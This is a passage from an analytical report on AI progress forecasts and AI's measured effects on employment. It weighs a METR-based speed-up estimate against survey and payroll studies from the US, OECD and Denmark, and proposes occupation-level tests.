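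Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to futures that match METR's figure, gave February 2027.

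The group has revised its view of the pace of AI progress in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario, and later revised that to about 75%. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved its forecast for when AI could replace human programmers at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

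Much therefore depends on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A speed-up of 1.3 times would remove most of the shift in the forecast, and one of 3 times would suggest a date earlier than February 2027.

The forecast is also about what AI can do, not how widely it is used. It would be compatible with slow change in most offices, because hospitals and courts take time to reorganise after a better model appears. The gap between ability and use is smallest in AI research, because the companies that build the models also employ the researchers, who don't need a licence or have opposing lawyers challenging their work.

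### What economy-wide data show so far

By mid-2026 no study had found a large effect on total employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no evidence of widespread job displacement in US payroll records through June in their revised paper. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over three years. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of answers indicated no change in employment due to AI. Increases (2.3%) slightly outnumbered decreases (2.0%), and the pattern had hardly changed in two years. Information was the only sector where fewer than 92% of answers indicated no change.

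The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the largest international surveys. They cover over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers in 13 countries, two of which took part only in the worker survey. The first results came out in December 2026, and OECD's *The employment impact of AI* sees no widespread displacement in them. Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives the details:

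- Of the employers that used AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff. Among other employers, 12% had cut staff.
- Of those that cut staff because of AI, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only dismissed people, and 31% had done both.
- Of the firms that linked cuts to AI, 47% said it had hurt junior staff more than experienced ones.
- Among workers, 8% knew of AI-related cuts at their employer, and 16% seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year.
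- Of the employers using AI, 71% expected no effect on staff numbers in the coming year.

The near-identical rates of staff cuts, 11% and 12%, are the most informative of these numbers. AI may still have had an effect, because firms that adopt it tend to be growing anyway and might have cut fewer staff without it.

The effects are larger for some groups than in the totals, and they fall on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations at 19%, compared with 16% in the November 2025 version of their paper, which used records through September of that year. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it to assist. The shortfall is smaller after accounting for education, and larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. OECD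 (2026) finds that young people's position in the labour market began to worsen before language models appeared, and does not attribute this to AI.

Two studies from Denmark seem to contradict each other. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Bonin and colleagues at the Danish central bank followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, those firms employed 11% fewer people than expected from their earlier growth, relative to firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment fell about 15% behind. In exposed occupations, employment at adopting firms was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring, and wages did not change.

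Timing explains some of the difference, since the gap was 6% after two years and kept widening. Differences in what the studies count explain more, because a survey of workers and their pay misses people whom firms never hired. But the central bank's result also calls for caution. Bonin and colleagues don't present it as the effect of AI, and they predicted each firm's path from its growth in 2021 and 2022. Firms that had hired unusually fast in those years, as many did after the pandemic, would have slowed down anyway. If those firms were also quicker to try AI, their slowdown would look like an effect of it.

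Even if the result is right, the effect barely shows in the national figures, because the shrinking firms employ too few people. AI-exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues trace only about a quarter of those losses to firms that had adopted AI.

National employment totals are a poor way to detect a shock to one occupation. The official US count includes 73,900 interpreters and translators, who hold fewer than one job in 2,000. If they all lost their work in a year, total employment would barely change. Surveys of employers would also miss many of them, because a firm that stops sending work to a freelancer has not cut its staff. The economy-wide evidence rules out a sudden shock everywhere by mid-2026, but it can't distinguish gradual change across many occupations from sudden change in a few small ones.

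### What one occupation could settle

Evidence from a single occupation can distinguish the accounts better if it covers the dates of each stage, the hours per unit of work and the volume of work, as well as the number of jobs.

| Account | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities arrive in waves | AI goes from usually failing to usually succeeding at one kind of task within about two years, shorter tasks first | Success rises by similar amounts on short and long tasks over the same years |
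| Workplaces adopt slowly | Many years pass between a usable tool and a change in most people's work, and the gains follow a reorganisation | Most people's work changes within two or three years of a usable tool, with little reorganisation |
| Language models spread quickly because they need little installation | Routine use and a fall in hours per unit arrive together | Nearly everyone uses the tool, but hours per unit stay the same |
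| The hardest remaining task limits the job | Better AI at the other tasks stops reducing hours per unit, until it can do the last one too | Customers or employers drop the hardest task and accept the result |

Job numbers alone don't show which account is right, because demand and interest rates affect them too. An occupation's average can also mislead, because if software reached one kind of text or scan suddenly and another gradually, the average would look gradual. It helps to identify the task and the date a usable tool became available before looking at employment figures, since almost any change can look sudden or gradual depending on the starting point.

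AI research is the occupation to watch for testing the AI Futures Project's forecast. The forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2027, an AI company would still choose the best human researchers working without AI over AI researchers working alone. Nobody will be able to observe that choice directly, since no company has to make it. A company could pass the threshold and keep hiring human researchers, because people working with AI may do better than either group alone. A better sign would be whether adding human researchers still speeds up the work.
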